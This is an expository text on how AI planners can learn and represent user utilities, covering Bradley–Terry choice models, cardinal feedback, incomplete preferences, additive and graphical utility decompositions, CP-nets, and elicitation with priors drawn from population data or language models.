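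When the choices come from many people, the scores also reflect how many of them agree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats fitting such scores as a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate score for each option, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their *Borda* scores, or how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival. Suppose 60 of 100 travellers rank the flight first, the train second and the bus third, while the other 40 are afraid of flying and rank the train first, the bus second and the flight third. The flight wins 60% of the time against either rival. The train wins 40% of the time against the flight and always beats the bus, for an average of 70%. The train therefore gets the highest score, and a planner that used the scores as a default would book it even for the 60 travellers who prefer to fly.

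### Asking how much better

Developers train language models partly on choices of this kind, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that no amount of such data can identify the best model.

Their proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt and Model 2 to the second. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more, so one prefers Model 1 overall and the other prefers Model 2. Any algorithm that uses only their choices between single responses must select the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them. Budgeting for a year's travel poses the same problem. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a model facing many prompts is mathematically like a decision facing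 many possible states of the world, which is why choosing between models requires cardinal utilities, just as choosing between lotteries does.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that choice frequencies don't provide the missing weights, using an example much like the 101 dollars. People nearly always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements the same size. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, and nobody can calculate a frequency from one choice.

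Five labellers gave cardinal feedback by stating their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. The labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 such judgements on pairs of responses from existing datasets, though no money changed hands. They reported that stating an amount made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer. On a small set that several of them labelled, their judgements agreed about 67% of the time.

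To test whether Bradley–Terry scores already contained this information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. For new pairs, they compared each model's difference in scores with the amount a labeller had stated. The mean squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. They report only this relative figure, which doesn't show how close either model came to the stated amounts. The comparison also favours the model trained on amounts, because its training minimized this kind of error. Still, if the amounts had been noise, or if the choices had already captured them, the gap should have been much smaller.

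They also argue against the Bradley–Terry model on the grounds that the stated amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic curve would predict. This argument seems weaker to me than the prediction test.

The model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in choices between one pair of options, but does not restrict how differences are distributed across thousands of pairs.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a planner's task. Labellers compared two language models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge each model as a whole. The stated amounts matched the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and the plain choices in 83%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so plain choices were usually enough. In those 48, the amounts were right 92% of the time and the choices 33%, with ties counted as right for both.

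A planner could ask its user similar questions, such as how much she would pay to avoid changing trains. The method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to her, which is reasonable for the price of a better seat but not for a sum that would empty her bank account. It also doesn't measure her attitude to risk. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as another possible source of cardinal feedback, and the standard gamble is one such choice.

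### Equal, unlearned or unranked

Suppose a planner gives the same number to two apartments, a quiet one far from the user's work and a noisy one close to it. The user may be *indifferent*, finding them equally good. She may prefer one, but the planner hasn't yet learned which. Or she may have thought about both and still not rank them, because quiet and closeness matter to her in different ways. In the last case her preferences are *incomplete*, which violates the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

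*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls an unranked pair of options a *preferential gap*. Its example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

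A small improvement to one option can help to tell a gap in the user's preferences from indifference. Suppose the landlord of the quiet apartment fits better windows, making it slightly quieter. If the user was indifferent between the two apartments, she should now prefer the quiet one. If she hadn't ranked them, she may well remain undecided, even though she prefers the new windows to the old ones. When the planner just lacks information, it can ask her which apartment she prefers.

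Bradley–Terry scores can't represent the undecided user. Suppose she picks each apartment half the time before the change, and prefers the new windows to the old ones 99% of the time. The model then predicts that she will choose the improved apartment over the noisy one 99% of the time. If she still picks each about half the time, no set of scores fits her choices. But a user with complete preferences might produce the same pattern if she found the windows easy to judge and the apartments hard to compare, so choice frequencies alone don't show which kind of user she is.

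The planner can get better evidence by accepting "I can't compare these" as an answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that people who label responses for language models usually don't have this option. They prove that a person who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the system learning from her. She may choose at random, and so reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as her error, even though it happened because she was forced to rank the options.

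### Sets of utility functions

In 1962, Robert Aumann studied expected utility without the completeness axiom. He showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can still agree with every preference the person has. But the function also ranks the pairs she leaves unranked, so the planner can't tell from it which pairs those are.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions, *U*. A person finds plan *p* at least as good as plan *q* exactly when every function in the set agrees:

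EU(p, u) ≥ EU(q, u) for every u in U

If one function ranks *p* strictly above *q* and another ranks *q* strictly above *p*, she doesn't rank the two plans. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), which uses this model, describes her as reserving judgement. If every function gives the two plans the same expected utility, she is indifferent. If the set contains only one function, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

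We can describe the apartments by two attributes, quiet and closeness to work, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the user's utility be *w* times quiet plus (1 − *w*) times closeness. She regards every weight *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 as reasonable and has no view about which of them is right. Each weight in this range gives one function in the set:

| Apartment | Quiet | Closeness | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.6 |
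|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Quiet, new windows | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Central | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Middling | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Utility is linear in *w*, so an apartment with higher utility at both ends of the range has higher utility throughout. The new windows are an improvement at every weight. But the central apartment has higher utility than the quiet one at 0.4 and lower utility at 0.6, with or without the windows, so she doesn't rank them.

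The planner can still rule out the poor and middling apartments. The poor one is worse than every other at every weight. Neither the quiet nor the central apartment beats the middling one at both ends of the range of weights, but at every weight one of those two has a utility of at least 0.6. A coin toss between them has an expected utility of exactly 0.6 whatever the weight, so the user prefers even the coin toss to the middling apartment.

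If the landlord has fitted the windows, the improved quiet apartment and the central one remain. Either is consistent with her preferences, so the planner can show her both and explain the trade-off. If it has to choose without her, it needs a rule from outside her preferences, such as limiting the largest possible regret.

A planner can also use a set of utility functions when it doesn't know the user's weight. In that case, one weight in the range is correct, and a good question can narrow the range. The planner can also assign probabilities to the weights and average over them. If the user's preferences are actually incomplete, averaging would produce a preference she doesn't have. At the average weight of 0.5, the improved quiet apartment has a utility of 0.625 and the central one 0.6, so the planner would confidently recommend the quiet one.

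Incomplete preferences can lead a planner to leave the user worse off when it makes several choices in a row. Suppose it has secured the quiet apartment with new windows. It could swap this for the central apartment, since the user doesn't rank the two, and later swap the central apartment for a quiet one that differs from the first only in having old windows. Her preferences permit each swap, but she ends up with something worse than she had at the start. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to defend completeness as a requirement of rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Elliott Thornley's reply that the planner can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that the user likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap, but it has to keep a record of the options it has turned down.

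### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object more broadly to approaches that treat preferences as an adequate representation of human values and try to satisfy them, which they call *preferentist*. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) gives some idea of how common these approaches are. It examines 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

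Sets of utility functions deal with preferential gaps, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a complete preference leaves out too much. It records that a person favours one option over another, but not why. Suppose two travellers avoid the same airline, one because it often cancels flights and the other because it treats its staff badly. They rank today's flights identically, so the same utility function over price, arrival time and airline fits both. If the airline stops cancelling flights but still treats its staff badly, only the first traveller will want to fly with it. A planner given only their rankings can't predict this difference.

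A designer could respond by giving the outcomes better attributes, such as punctuality and the treatment of staff. This works in many cases, as it did for the car buyer's idea of safety, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that it works in all of them. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. The researchers suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and finally decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked.

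Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people's preferences change as they learn, reconsider, and adapt to what is available, sometimes in oppressive or addictive surroundings. Expected utility theory explains how to act on a given set of preferences, but not whether they are worth acting on. The researchers therefore want an AI system to follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want the people it affects to negotiate and agree on those standards.

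The best available reply draws on their own concession that people are often willing to weigh their values against each other in fairly narrow decisions without sharp practical or moral dilemmas, and that a single number per outcome can represent the result. Their examples are buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. They add that even a badly learned function does limited damage if the system is confined to its task. They also acknowledge that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A list of every comparison a person might make would take up enormous space and give little guidance in a new situation.

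This reply is persuasive for a planner that books journeys. The planner has to choose one ticket, so it must weigh price against time, and a user who has told it how she makes that trade-off loses little by expressing it as a number. The utility function then represents how she weighs her values in one kind of decision, and isn't meant to be a complete account of them.

It is much weaker for decisions such as prenatal testing, where the options may involve values that a woman can't or won't trade against each other. The kind of task also doesn't guarantee that a decision is narrow. A traveller's usual weights for price and comfort may suit all her business trips, but they are a poor guide when she has to choose between reaching a dying parent tonight and being home for her child's operation tomorrow. A planner should ask her to make that choice, even if its utility function scores one journey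 higher.

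## Splitting a large utility function into smaller parts

A planner that stores a utility for every outcome soon needs too many numbers to collect. Ten attributes with three possible values each give 3¹⁰ outcomes, or 59,049. The best and worst outcomes fix the scale, and the user has to answer a standard gamble for each of the other 59,047. Answering one a minute, day and night, would take 41 days.

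People's preferences usually have some structure. For example, if a traveller's liking for window seats doesn't depend on when she arrives, the planner can learn about seats and arrival times separately and combine the answers. But it is hard to know which attributes the planner can separate.

### Adding up the attributes

The simplest structure is *additive utility*, in which each attribute makes its own contribution to the total:

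u(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Each function vᵢ runs from 0 for the attribute's worst value to 1 for its best, and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. In *2534 Lecture 3*, Boutilier (2014) values a car by its colour, doors and power, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A red two-door car has the best colour and the best number of doors, and its 280-horsepower engine scores 0.7. Its utility is therefore 0.2 · 1 + 0.3 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.85. For ten attributes with three values each, the planner needs only ten scores, one for each attribute's middle value, and nine weights, since the tenth weight follows from the others.

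An additive utility function is exact only if the user is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each value of each attribute the same probability, however the lotteries combine those values. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example in which this condition fails. A person assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy, and 0 to being neither. One lottery gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, for an expected utility of 2. A second lottery gives her both or neither, each with probability 1/2, for an expected utility of 2.5. Both lotteries give her an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth, but she prefers the second, in which the two always come together.

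A person may always prefer health to illness, whether or not she is wealthy, and always prefer wealth to poverty, whether or not she is healthy. Fixed rankings like these are not enough to justify calculating her total utility by adding a separate utility for each attribute.

Boutilier sketches a proof that the lottery condition is enough. Take two attributes and any reference outcome (r₁, r₂). Compare an even chance of (x₁, x₂) or (r₁, r₂) with an even chance of (x₁, r₂) or (r₁, x₂). Each value has the same probability in both lotteries, so the user is indifferent between them and their expected utilities are equal. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives:

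u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, r₂) + u(r₁, x₂) − u(r₁, r₂)

The right-hand side is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, so the utility is additive. The planner can work out the utility of any outcome from the utilities of outcomes that differ from the reference in only one attribute.

### When attributes interact

Suppose a planner orders dinner for a user who prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat. An additive function would give her dinner a utility of f(main course) + g(wine). Her preference for white with fish requires f(fish) + g(white) to exceed f(fish) + g(red), so g(white) must be larger than g(red). Her preference for red with meat requires the opposite, so no additive function can represent both preferences.

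The planner can solve this by giving the main course and the wine a joint term. A *generalized additive* utility function, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed in 1967, is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes. The groups may overlap. If the user also likes fruit after white wine and cheese after red, her function could be:

u(main course, wine, dessert) = f(main course, wine) + g(wine, dessert)

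| Main course and wine | f | Wine and dessert | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, white | 0.8 | White, fruit | 0.2 |
| Fish, red | 0.5 | White, cheese | 0 |
| Meat, red | 0.7 | Red, fruit | 0.1 |
| Meat, white | 0 | Red, cheese | 0.2 |

Her best dinner is fish, white wine and fruit, with a utility of 1, and her worst is meat, white wine and cheese, with a utility of 0. If dessert is fruit, fish has a utility of 1 with white wine and 0.6 with red, while meat has 0.2 with white and 0.8 with red. If dessert is cheese, she still prefers white wine with fish and red with meat.

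Splitting the function saves nothing in the dinner example, because the parts still need eight numbers to cover eight possible dinners, but the saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. If ten attributes with three values each formed a chain of this kind, the function would have nine terms with nine entries each, or 81 numbers instead of 59,049.

The individual terms are harder to interpret than those of an additive function. Subtracting 0.4 from both white-wine entries in f and adding 0.4 to both white-wine entries in g leaves every dinner's utility unchanged, but f now gives 0.4 to fish with white and 0.5 to fish with red, as though the user preferred red with fish. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, conclude that the terms have no intrinsic meaning. They prove that if every attribute has a fixed direction of improvement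 and no term contains more than two attributes, the planner can choose terms that never fall when an attribute improves. This result doesn't cover the dinner, since neither wine is better with every main course.

### Reading the terms from a graph

Bacchus and Grove use *conditional additive independence* to decide which attributes belong together. Two groups of attributes, X and Y, are conditionally additively independent given a third group, Z, if they are additively independent whenever Z is held at fixed values. This means that, with Z fixed, the user cares about the probabilities of X and of Y but not about any correlation between them. When the three groups contain all the attributes, the condition holds exactly when the utility can be written as a function of X and Z plus a function of Y and Z.

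In the dinner example, the main course and dessert are independent in this sense given the wine. When the wine is red, an even chance of fish with cheese (utility 0.7) or meat with fruit (0.8) gives the user an average utility of 0.75. An even chance of fish with fruit (0.6) or meat with cheese (0.9) gives the same average.

The designer can record such independencies in a graph with a node for each attribute. A link joins two attributes unless they are additively independent when all the others are fixed. The dinner graph is a chain that runs from main course to wine to dessert. Wine *separates* the other two because every path between them passes through it. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph in which separation corresponds exactly to conditional additive independence. The utility function then has one term for each group of attributes that are all linked to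 one another, provided no other attribute could be added to the group. In the dinner graph, these groups are main course with wine, and wine with dessert.

The graph can still miss useful structure. Suppose a utility function has the form f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z). Each pair of attributes shares a term, so the graph is a triangle, which corresponds to a single term over all three. With ten values per attribute, that term would require a table of 1,000 entries, although three tables of 100 would be enough. Bacchus and Grove define *generalized additive independence* to capture this form. It requires the user to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probability to every combination of values within each group of attributes. Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could discover this condition directly, so the simpler condition remains useful in practice.

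Splitting the function also makes plans easier to evaluate. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the planner can deal with each term separately. Suppose a restaurant serves whatever is available, with these probabilities:

- Fish with white 0.5, fish with red 0.1, and meat with red 0.4.
- White with fruit 0.4, white with cheese 0.1, red with fruit 0.2, and red with cheese 0.3.

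The expected value is 0.73 for the first term and 0.16 for the second, so the expected utility of dinner there is 0.89. The planner can calculate this without an estimate of how often cheese follows fish.

The planner still has to compute the probabilities for each group of attributes, which can be slow if the attributes depend on one another in complicated ways. Bacchus and Grove point out that this takes almost no computation when the planner's model of probabilities already keeps the attributes of each group together. Otherwise, the planner has to add links to that model, and each link slows the calculation.

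### Conditional rankings

Users may find it easier to say which wine they prefer with fish than to give a number for each combination of dish and wine. A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, stores such preferences. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) ask the user which other attributes affect her ranking of each attribute's values. Those attributes become its *parents*, and an arrow points from each parent to the attribute it affects. The user then ranks the attribute's values for every combination of its parents' values, all else being equal.

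In one of their examples, a diner always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. He prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These statements are enough to rank all four meals:

1. Fish soup with white wine
2. Fish soup with red wine
3. Vegetable soup with red wine
4. Vegetable soup with white wine

The second meal ranks above the third because both include red wine and he prefers fish soup whatever the wine. He never said that soup mattered more than wine, but his statements imply it. In a CP-net, a worse value for a parent always matters more than a worse value for its child.

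To find the best outcome, a planner starts with the attributes that have no parents, gives each its preferred value, and works down the arrows. This also works when some values are already fixed. If the restaurant has run out of white wine, the planner sets the wine to red and still chooses fish soup. Software has used the same method to arrange medical records on a screen. A physician specifies which images and notes should appear together, and when a reader opens or hides one, the software finds the best arrangement of the rest.

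Comparing two particular outcomes is harder. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), this problem is NP-hard even when the arrows form no loops, so no known method stays fast in every case as the network grows. The net may also not determine which outcome the person prefers. For example, someone may prefer a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. These preferences don't determine whether a black jacket with white trousers is better than a white jacket with black trousers. CP-nets also don't represent attitudes to risk, so they rarely determine which of two lotteries the person prefers.

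A CP-net can misrepresent a user who only wants two things to match. Suppose she says she doesn't mind whether she has fish or meat, but wants white wine with fish and red with meat. In the net, "doesn't mind" means indifference with everything else held equal, including the wine. This implies that she prefers fish with white to fish with red, likes fish with red and meat with red equally, prefers meat with red to meat with white, and likes meat with white and fish with white equally. Together, these comparisons rank fish with white above itself. The planner can use this contradiction to detect its mistake, which was to assume that she doesn't mind which main course she gets even once the wine has been chosen.

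Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013), in *UCP-Networks*, combine these networks with generalized additive utility. A *UCP-net* has a term for each attribute, which gives numerical values to that attribute for every combination of its parents' values. For the soup example, the numbers could be:

- Fish soup adds 0.6, and vegetable soup adds 0.
- With fish soup, white wine adds 0.4 and red adds 0.
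- With vegetable soup, red wine adds 0.2 and white adds 0.

The four meals then have utilities of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, in the same order as before. The planner can compare any two meals by adding up each meal's terms, and it can calculate expected utilities. It can still find the best meal by working down the arrows, which is not generally possible for a generalized additive function.

This works because each attribute must outweigh its children. Changing from fish soup to vegetable soup lowers the utility by 0.6, and the wine can add back at most 0.2. If fish soup added only 0.1, vegetable soup with red wine would have a utility of 0.2 and fish soup with red wine only 0.1, so the diner would no longer prefer fish soup when the wine is red. To check a network, the planner makes this comparison for each attribute, looking only at its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

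Not every utility function can be split this way. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with utilities of 9, 1, 2 and 8. These could belong to a diner who values fish with white wine at 9, fish with red at 1, meat with white at 2 and meat with red at 8. Her favourite wine depends on the main course and vice versa, so neither can be the other's only parent. A designer can merge the two into a single attribute with four values, but merging many attributes would bring back the large table.

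The planner can sometimes choose without calculating every term. In the soup example, the wine term varies by at most 0.4. If one restaurant has fish soup with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the soup term puts the first ahead by 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.42. No difference in wine could reverse this, so the planner does not need to check either wine list. Boutilier and colleagues suggest starting with the terms at the top of the network, which tend to matter most, and dropping any plan whose remaining terms cannot make up the difference.

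### Asking about a few attributes at a time

Even when the utility function is short, the planner has to get the function's numbers from the user. Standard gambles over complete outcomes are tiring when each outcome has twenty attributes, and the user may lose track of what she is comparing. But she can't value fish with white wine on its own, because value can shift between overlapping terms. If fruit follows, her favourite pairing is fish with white wine, which she values at 1, compared with 0.8 for meat with red, but if cheese follows, she prefers meat with red, at 0.9 compared with 0.8 for fish with white.

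*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) solves this by holding a few other attributes fixed. The planner first chooses a reference outcome, such as the user's usual dinner of fish, white wine and fruit. For each term, it then finds the outside attributes that share another term with any of the term's own attributes, and holds them at their reference values. Once these are fixed, the user's answer doesn't depend on the remaining attributes. If coffee interacted only with dessert, a question about the main course and wine would have to mention dessert but not coffee.

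To value pairings of main course and wine, the planner keeps dessert fixed at fruit. The person's best pairing is fish with white wine, and the worst is meat with white wine. The planner gives these local values of 1 and 0, and uses standard gambles between them to value the other pairings. The person is indifferent between fish with red wine and a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst pairings, so fish with red gets a local value of 0.5. Meat with red gets 0.75.

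To score combinations of wine and dessert, the planner keeps the main course fixed as fish. White with fruit is the best combination and red with fruit is the worst. On the scale between them, white with cheese gets 0.5 and red with cheese gets 0.25.

The two scales have different units. To convert between them, the planner places the best and worst combinations for each term on the overall scale, which takes at most two questions about complete outcomes per term. Fish, white and fruit is the best dinner, so its utility is 1 by definition. The planner asks about meat, white and fruit and finds that its utility is 0.2. Fish, red and fruit is halfway between these two on the local scale, so its utility is 0.6.

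The planner now has enough information to value dinners it has never asked about. Meat, red and fruit is 0.2 + 0.75 · 0.8 = 0.8, and fish, red and cheese is 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.7. For meat, red and cheese:

u(meat, red, cheese) = u(meat, red, fruit) + u(fish, red, cheese) − u(fish, red, fruit) = 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9

The subtraction stops the planner from counting the shared part twice. More terms create more overlaps to add and subtract, but the planner can work these out from the graph before it asks the person any questions.

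Braziunas and Boutilier tested their approach on a simulated car-rental problem with 26 attributes and nearly 62 billion possible combinations. The utility function had 13 terms, each with at most five attributes, and was specified by 378 numbers. The planner began with a prior over the local values and asked whether particular values exceeded some threshold. When it chose questions for their expected value of information, 50 questions reduced the utility lost through imperfect recommendations by at least half. Asking 100 random questions reduced the loss by at most 20%.

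The simulation favoured the method because the simulated users answered without error, and the planner already knew the structure of their utilities and the values that put the terms on one scale. The calculations took about a second per question, which is fast enough for a conversation, but the simulation did not test whether real users would find the questions easy.

### When an assumed independence is false

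The person described earlier values health and wealth more when she has both. A planner that assumes additive utility might use having neither as its reference. It would learn that health alone is worth 2 and wealth alone is worth 1, and would add these to get 3 for having both, when the true value is 5.

This can lead the planner to choose the wrong plan. Suppose one plan gives her an even chance of being both healthy and wealthy or neither, and another is certain to make her healthy but not wealthy. Her true expected utility is 2.5 for the first plan and 2 for the second, so she prefers the first. The planner values the first at only 1.5 and chooses the second.

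Choosing a different reference moves the error to another outcome. If the planner started from having both, it would value that outcome correctly but value having neither at −2 instead of 0. An additive model fitted this way is exact for outcomes that differ from the reference in one attribute. The errors appear when several attributes change at once, and the planner has asked no questions about those outcomes.

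More questions of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Braziunas and Boutilier note that the answers to their method's questions can never be inconsistent, and that the method needs a suitable structure to begin with. A designer might get this structure from the user or from data on many people, but a structure from either source could be wrong for her. The planner therefore has to ask some questions whose answers could contradict its assumptions.

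One simple way to check whether a utility function is additive is to take two options that share the same value for one attribute, change that shared value, and see whether the user's ranking reverses. Grabisch and Labreuche describe an examiner who compares students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages. When two students both have 40 in mathematics, the examiner prefers the one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to the one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages. If both have 80 in mathematics, the preference reverses, because the examiner no longer needs physics to make up for weak mathematics. In an additive function, the mathematics mark would add the same amount to both students' utilities, so it could not affect the comparison.

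A reversal disproves additivity, but additivity can also fail without one, as in the example of health and wealth. The even-chance lotteries in Boutilier's proof are a more sensitive test. The planner can ask whether the person prefers an even chance of getting both or neither over an even chance of getting only health or only wealth. The expected utilities are 2.5 and 1.5, so a clear preference for the first lottery reveals the interaction. To test conditional independence, the planner asks the same kind of question while holding the separating attributes fixed, as it did with red wine above.

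A similar test applies to functions whose terms contain at most two attributes. For health and wealth, the interaction is the extra value of having both, 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. Grabisch and Labreuche's work implies that such an interaction must stay the same whatever values the other attributes take. If it were 2 for a person with a family and 4 for the same person living alone, the planner would need a term with all three attributes.

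The planner can also test its model as a whole by predicting the utility of an outcome far from the reference, then asking the user about it. If it predicts 0.9 for meat, red wine and cheese but the user gives 0.6, either the structure is wrong or one of her answers was inaccurate. Repeating a few earlier questions helps to distinguish these cases by showing how much her answers to the same question vary.

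Testing every pair of attributes for interactions would take too long, because the car-rental problem has 325 pairs and each can take many combinations of values. But the planner only needs to find interactions large enough to change its decision. If the best plan leads by 0.3 and a missing term could vary by no more than 0.1, leaving the term out can't change which plan is best. The planner should concentrate on close decisions, and on attributes that the leading plans combine in different ways.

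When the planner finds an interaction between attributes that matters, it can add a term that includes them, but it then has to ask more questions. Sometimes a designer can avoid the extra term by redefining an attribute, as Haddawy and Hanks did when they counted only the tomatoes that a warehouse could still use.

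## Learning utilities by asking questions

Splitting a utility function into parts reduces how many numbers a planner needs, but the simulated car-rental problem still needed 378, and few people would answer hundreds of questions to hire a car. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, report that women considering prenatal tests could value about ten outcomes an hour, and that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions as people tired. A prenatal testing decision has 108 possible outcomes, each a combination of values for five attributes, so valuing them all would take about eleven hours.

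A planner can ask far fewer questions if it starts with a reasonable guess about the user's utilities and asks only questions whose answers might change its decision. The guess is a *prior over utilities*, a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have.

The planner can already choose a plan using this distribution. Because expected utility is a weighted sum, the planner can replace each unknown utility with its average and calculate as usual. If the train's utility is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the planner uses 0.7. This assumes that the possible utility functions share a scale, which is itself a problem.

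### Starting from other people's utilities

The prior can come from people who have already completed a full interview. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013, first presented in 1998) used 55 complete utility functions from women at a prenatal clinic, each covering 22 outcomes. The scale runs from 0 for the woman's own death to 1 for a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy.

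They sorted the functions into clusters so that one plan would suit everyone in a cluster. For this purpose, two women are similar if each would lose little by following the plan that is best for the other. If *u* and *v* are their utility functions, the first woman's loss is:

loss(u, v) = EU(best plan for u, u) − EU(best plan for v, u)

The distance between the utility functions u and v is the average of loss(u, v) and loss(v, u). In the travel example, where the flight leaves with probability 0.8, two travellers who give the train utilities of 0.3 and 0.7 are at distance zero, because both should fly. Travellers who give it 0.7 and 0.9 are at distance 0.1, even though their utilities are closer, because the first should fly and the second should take the train. Each would lose 0.1 by taking the other's ticket.

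The decision model allowed 18 sensible strategies, such as having the earlier test and ending the pregnancy only after a positive result. Only four of the 18 were best for any woman in the database. These were the same four at every age the researchers tried, although the number of women in each cluster changed with age.

To place a new woman in a cluster, the researchers built a tree of yes-or-no questions. Some ask which of two outcomes she prefers. Others ask whether she prefers an outcome to a standard gamble with a fixed probability, which is easier than finding the exact probability at which she is indifferent. At each point in the tree, the algorithm picks the question that best separates the clusters. In the trees they show, a teenager answers at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five, while a full interview would need 22 values.

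The questions also differ with age. A teenager is very unlikely to have a child with Down's syndrome, so only an extreme utility for that outcome would change the usual advice to do nothing, and her tree starts with a question about it. The tree for 45-year-olds depends more on attitudes to abortion and miscarriage. Its mistakes are also more serious, probably because the outcomes on which women differ most are more likely at 45, so small differences in utility can change the best plan.

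The tree must put every new woman into one of the existing clusters, and it doesn't estimate how much she might lose if she resembles none of the 55. In 2000, Chajewska and Koller replaced the fixed clusters with a probability distribution. They assume that the population contains several types of people, and that within each type the numbers in the utility function follow a *Gaussian* distribution, or bell curve. The combined distribution, a *mixture of Gaussians*, records the average and spread of each number and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. The planner can therefore use an answer about one outcome to update its estimates of others.

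Each type may also have its own way of splitting the utility function into terms. The algorithm tries adding an attribute to a term, removing one, or creating a new term. After each change, it refits the bell curves and keeps the change if a statistical score improves. A search of this kind can find generalized additive independence in a database, so nobody has to discover it directly, which Bacchus and Grove doubted anyone could do.

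Chajewska and Koller ran the search on interviews with 51 women and allowed up to three types. Models with three types scored best, and models that let the types have different structures scored higher than models that gave every type the same structure. The particular structures are much less certain. In tests on simulated data with two types, the search always produced one type with no independence at all and one that was fully additive when it had samples of 10 to 100 people, whatever the true structure was. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to recover the correct structure or one very close to it. The simulated problems were simpler than prenatal testing, so 51 women are almost certainly too few to identify the population's true structure, and Chajewska and Koller do not claim to have found it.

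The bell curves are useful even when the structure is doubtful, because they can correct for careless answers. Suppose people of this user's type give the train an average utility of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and her own answer of 0.9 has a typical error of 0.1. The best estimate is then halfway between, at 0.8. This correction improves accuracy on average, but it moves the estimates for someone with unusual tastes towards the group's average. If her answers are very unlikely under the model, Chajewska and Koller suggest asking her a few more questions to find out whether she is unusual or made a mistake.

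### Asking a language model for a prior

A new service has no database of earlier users. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) obtains a prior from a language model instead. The model receives a description of the choice and, optionally, facts about the user, such as her age, income and reason for travelling.

The weights in a utility function have no natural units, so a language model has no basis for choosing between 0.3 and 3 as the weight on travel time. The researchers therefore ask it for trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a particular commuter would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30, a minute is worth half a franc, so the weight on a minute of travel must be half the weight on a franc of cost. Where prices make no sense, the model rates each feature from −100 to 100.

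These weights become the means of a Gaussian prior. As the user makes choices, the system updates the prior with a *multinomial logit* model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to several.

The tests used seven datasets, covering Swiss and London travel, cars in the United States and China, electric cars, beer and credit cards. In each dataset, they measured how accurately the method predicted the choices of 100 people without seeing any of their earlier choices. The language model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior centred on zero for every weight. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London trips, overstate the improvement because the zero-centred prior did worse than random guessing on those datasets.

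A survey is a more useful comparison. Arcanjo and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model to the choices of more and more people until it outperformed the language model's prior. Measured by *log-loss*, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, the prior did as well as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 users, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy, it matched a survey of about six users at most on every dataset except beer, where it matched a survey of about 65. A company that can survey a few dozen customers would usually do better to survey them than to rely on the prior.

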